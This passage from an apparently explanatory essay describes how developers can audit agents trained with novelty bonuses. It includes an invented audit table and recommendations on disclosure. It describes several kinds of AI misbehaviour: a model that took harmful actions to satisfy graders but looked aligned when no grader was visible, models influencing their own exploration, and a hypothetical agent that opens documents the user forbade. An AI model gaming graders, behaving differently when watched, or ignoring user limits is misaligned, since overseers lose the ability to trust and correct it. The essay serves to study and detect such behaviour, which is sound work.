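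The next step is to test the model outside its training domain. These tests should cover abilities that the verifier never checked, such as factual knowledge and instruction following, and settings where a model that seeks novelty would have to find new ways to do so.

The developer then sets the coefficient to zero and continues training both this run and the run that never had a bonus for the same number of steps. If the behavior fades, that doesn't prove the model has lost it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on a simplified grammar quickly suppressed deleted rules, while the network's internal representations changed slowly. Even when given text that contained deleted rules, the network mostly continued with the rules it had kept. Prompting a model with examples of its old style could therefore miss a remaining effect. The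 developer could also restore the bonus briefly and check whether the behavior returns faster than it develops in the comparison run.

Finally, developers need to test agents on tasks where seeking novelty conflicts with following the user's instruction. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a situation "distinguishing" if pursuing the intended goal leads to clearly different results from pursuing a substitute. Such situations may be very rare in training but common in use. If 1% of ordinary test tasks are distinguishing and the agent fails all of them, its score falls by only one percentage point, so developers have to write these tests deliberately.

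Some of the tests should have no visible score or grader. The model in *training a misaligned reward seeker* took harmful actions to satisfy graders but appeared aligned in evaluations without a clear grader or a rewarded way to misbehave. A developer who tests only one of these conditions could reach the wrong conclusion.

### A hypothetical audit

Suppose a company trains an agent to answer questions by searching internal documents. A correct answer earns 1, plus 0.1 times the share of the rollout's opened documents that no other rollout in the group opened. The company trains three runs with different seeds at each bonus coefficient and tests each run when it first reaches 70% accuracy. All the numbers here are invented.

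| Measure | Coefficient −0.1 | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps to 70% accuracy | 520 | 500 | 400 |
| Documents opened per question | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Opens a forbidden document it has not read | 3% | 4% | 13% |
| Opens a forbidden document it has already read | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Opens a forbidden, unread item in a calendar app | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| General knowledge score | 60% | 62% | 60% |

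The bonus shortened training by 100 steps but more than tripled the rate at which the agent opened forbidden documents it had not read. For the three seeds, this rate was 10%, 13% and 16% with the bonus and 3%, 4% and 5% without it. If the bonus had no effect, the bonus runs would have the three highest rates one time in twenty.

When the agent had already read the document, it obeyed the same restriction as well as the comparison agent did, so it had not simply become worse at following instructions. It also behaved almost normally in the calendar app. This suggests a habit of opening unread documents rather than a broad disposition to seek novelty, though one unfamiliar app is little evidence. A broad disposition would be more plausible if the calendar figure had risen to 18%. The general knowledge score fell slightly whether the coefficient was positive or negative. This could be mild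 damage or noise, and the company would need to run more seeds to tell which.

The company then trains the bonus runs and the zero runs for another 200 steps without a bonus. The bonus agent now opens 7 documents per question instead of 9, and its rate of opening forbidden, unread documents falls from 13% to 11%. The zero runs stay at 6 documents and 4%. The further training removes most of the extra searching but little of the disobedience, because the task reward doesn't penalize opening a forbidden document. Training for longer on the same reward is therefore unlikely to be enough, and the company should either train the agent on tasks that enforce such restrictions or remove the bonus and start again.

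### What developers disclose

Some developers publish behavior specifications, which describe how they intend a model to act. Auxiliary terms usually appear in technical reports, if at all, and even detailed reports can omit settings. In the hypothetical case, a specification might require the agent to respect limits set by the user, while the training reward includes a bonus for opening documents that other rollouts left unread. Someone who reads only the specification would have no reason to test for this conflict.

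The specification can still be true despite the bonus, because later training may correct the behavior. But Yang and colleagues say the reward function directly determines what behaviors a policy will learn, so a description of intended behavior is incomplete without the incentives used in training.

A useful disclosure would give each auxiliary term's formula, definition of novelty, coefficient and schedule, any gate or cap, and the training stages that used it. It would also report the results of matched runs without the term. Developers who may not want to reveal valuable training methods could give the details to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the kind of term and the measured side effects.

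Auditors would also need checkpoints saved during training. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing these because a model's score on alignment tests after training may reflect its prediction of what the grader prefers. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) add that a model may influence its own exploration during training. With checkpoints from the matched runs, an auditor could see when a behavior first appeared and whether the bonus was active at the time.
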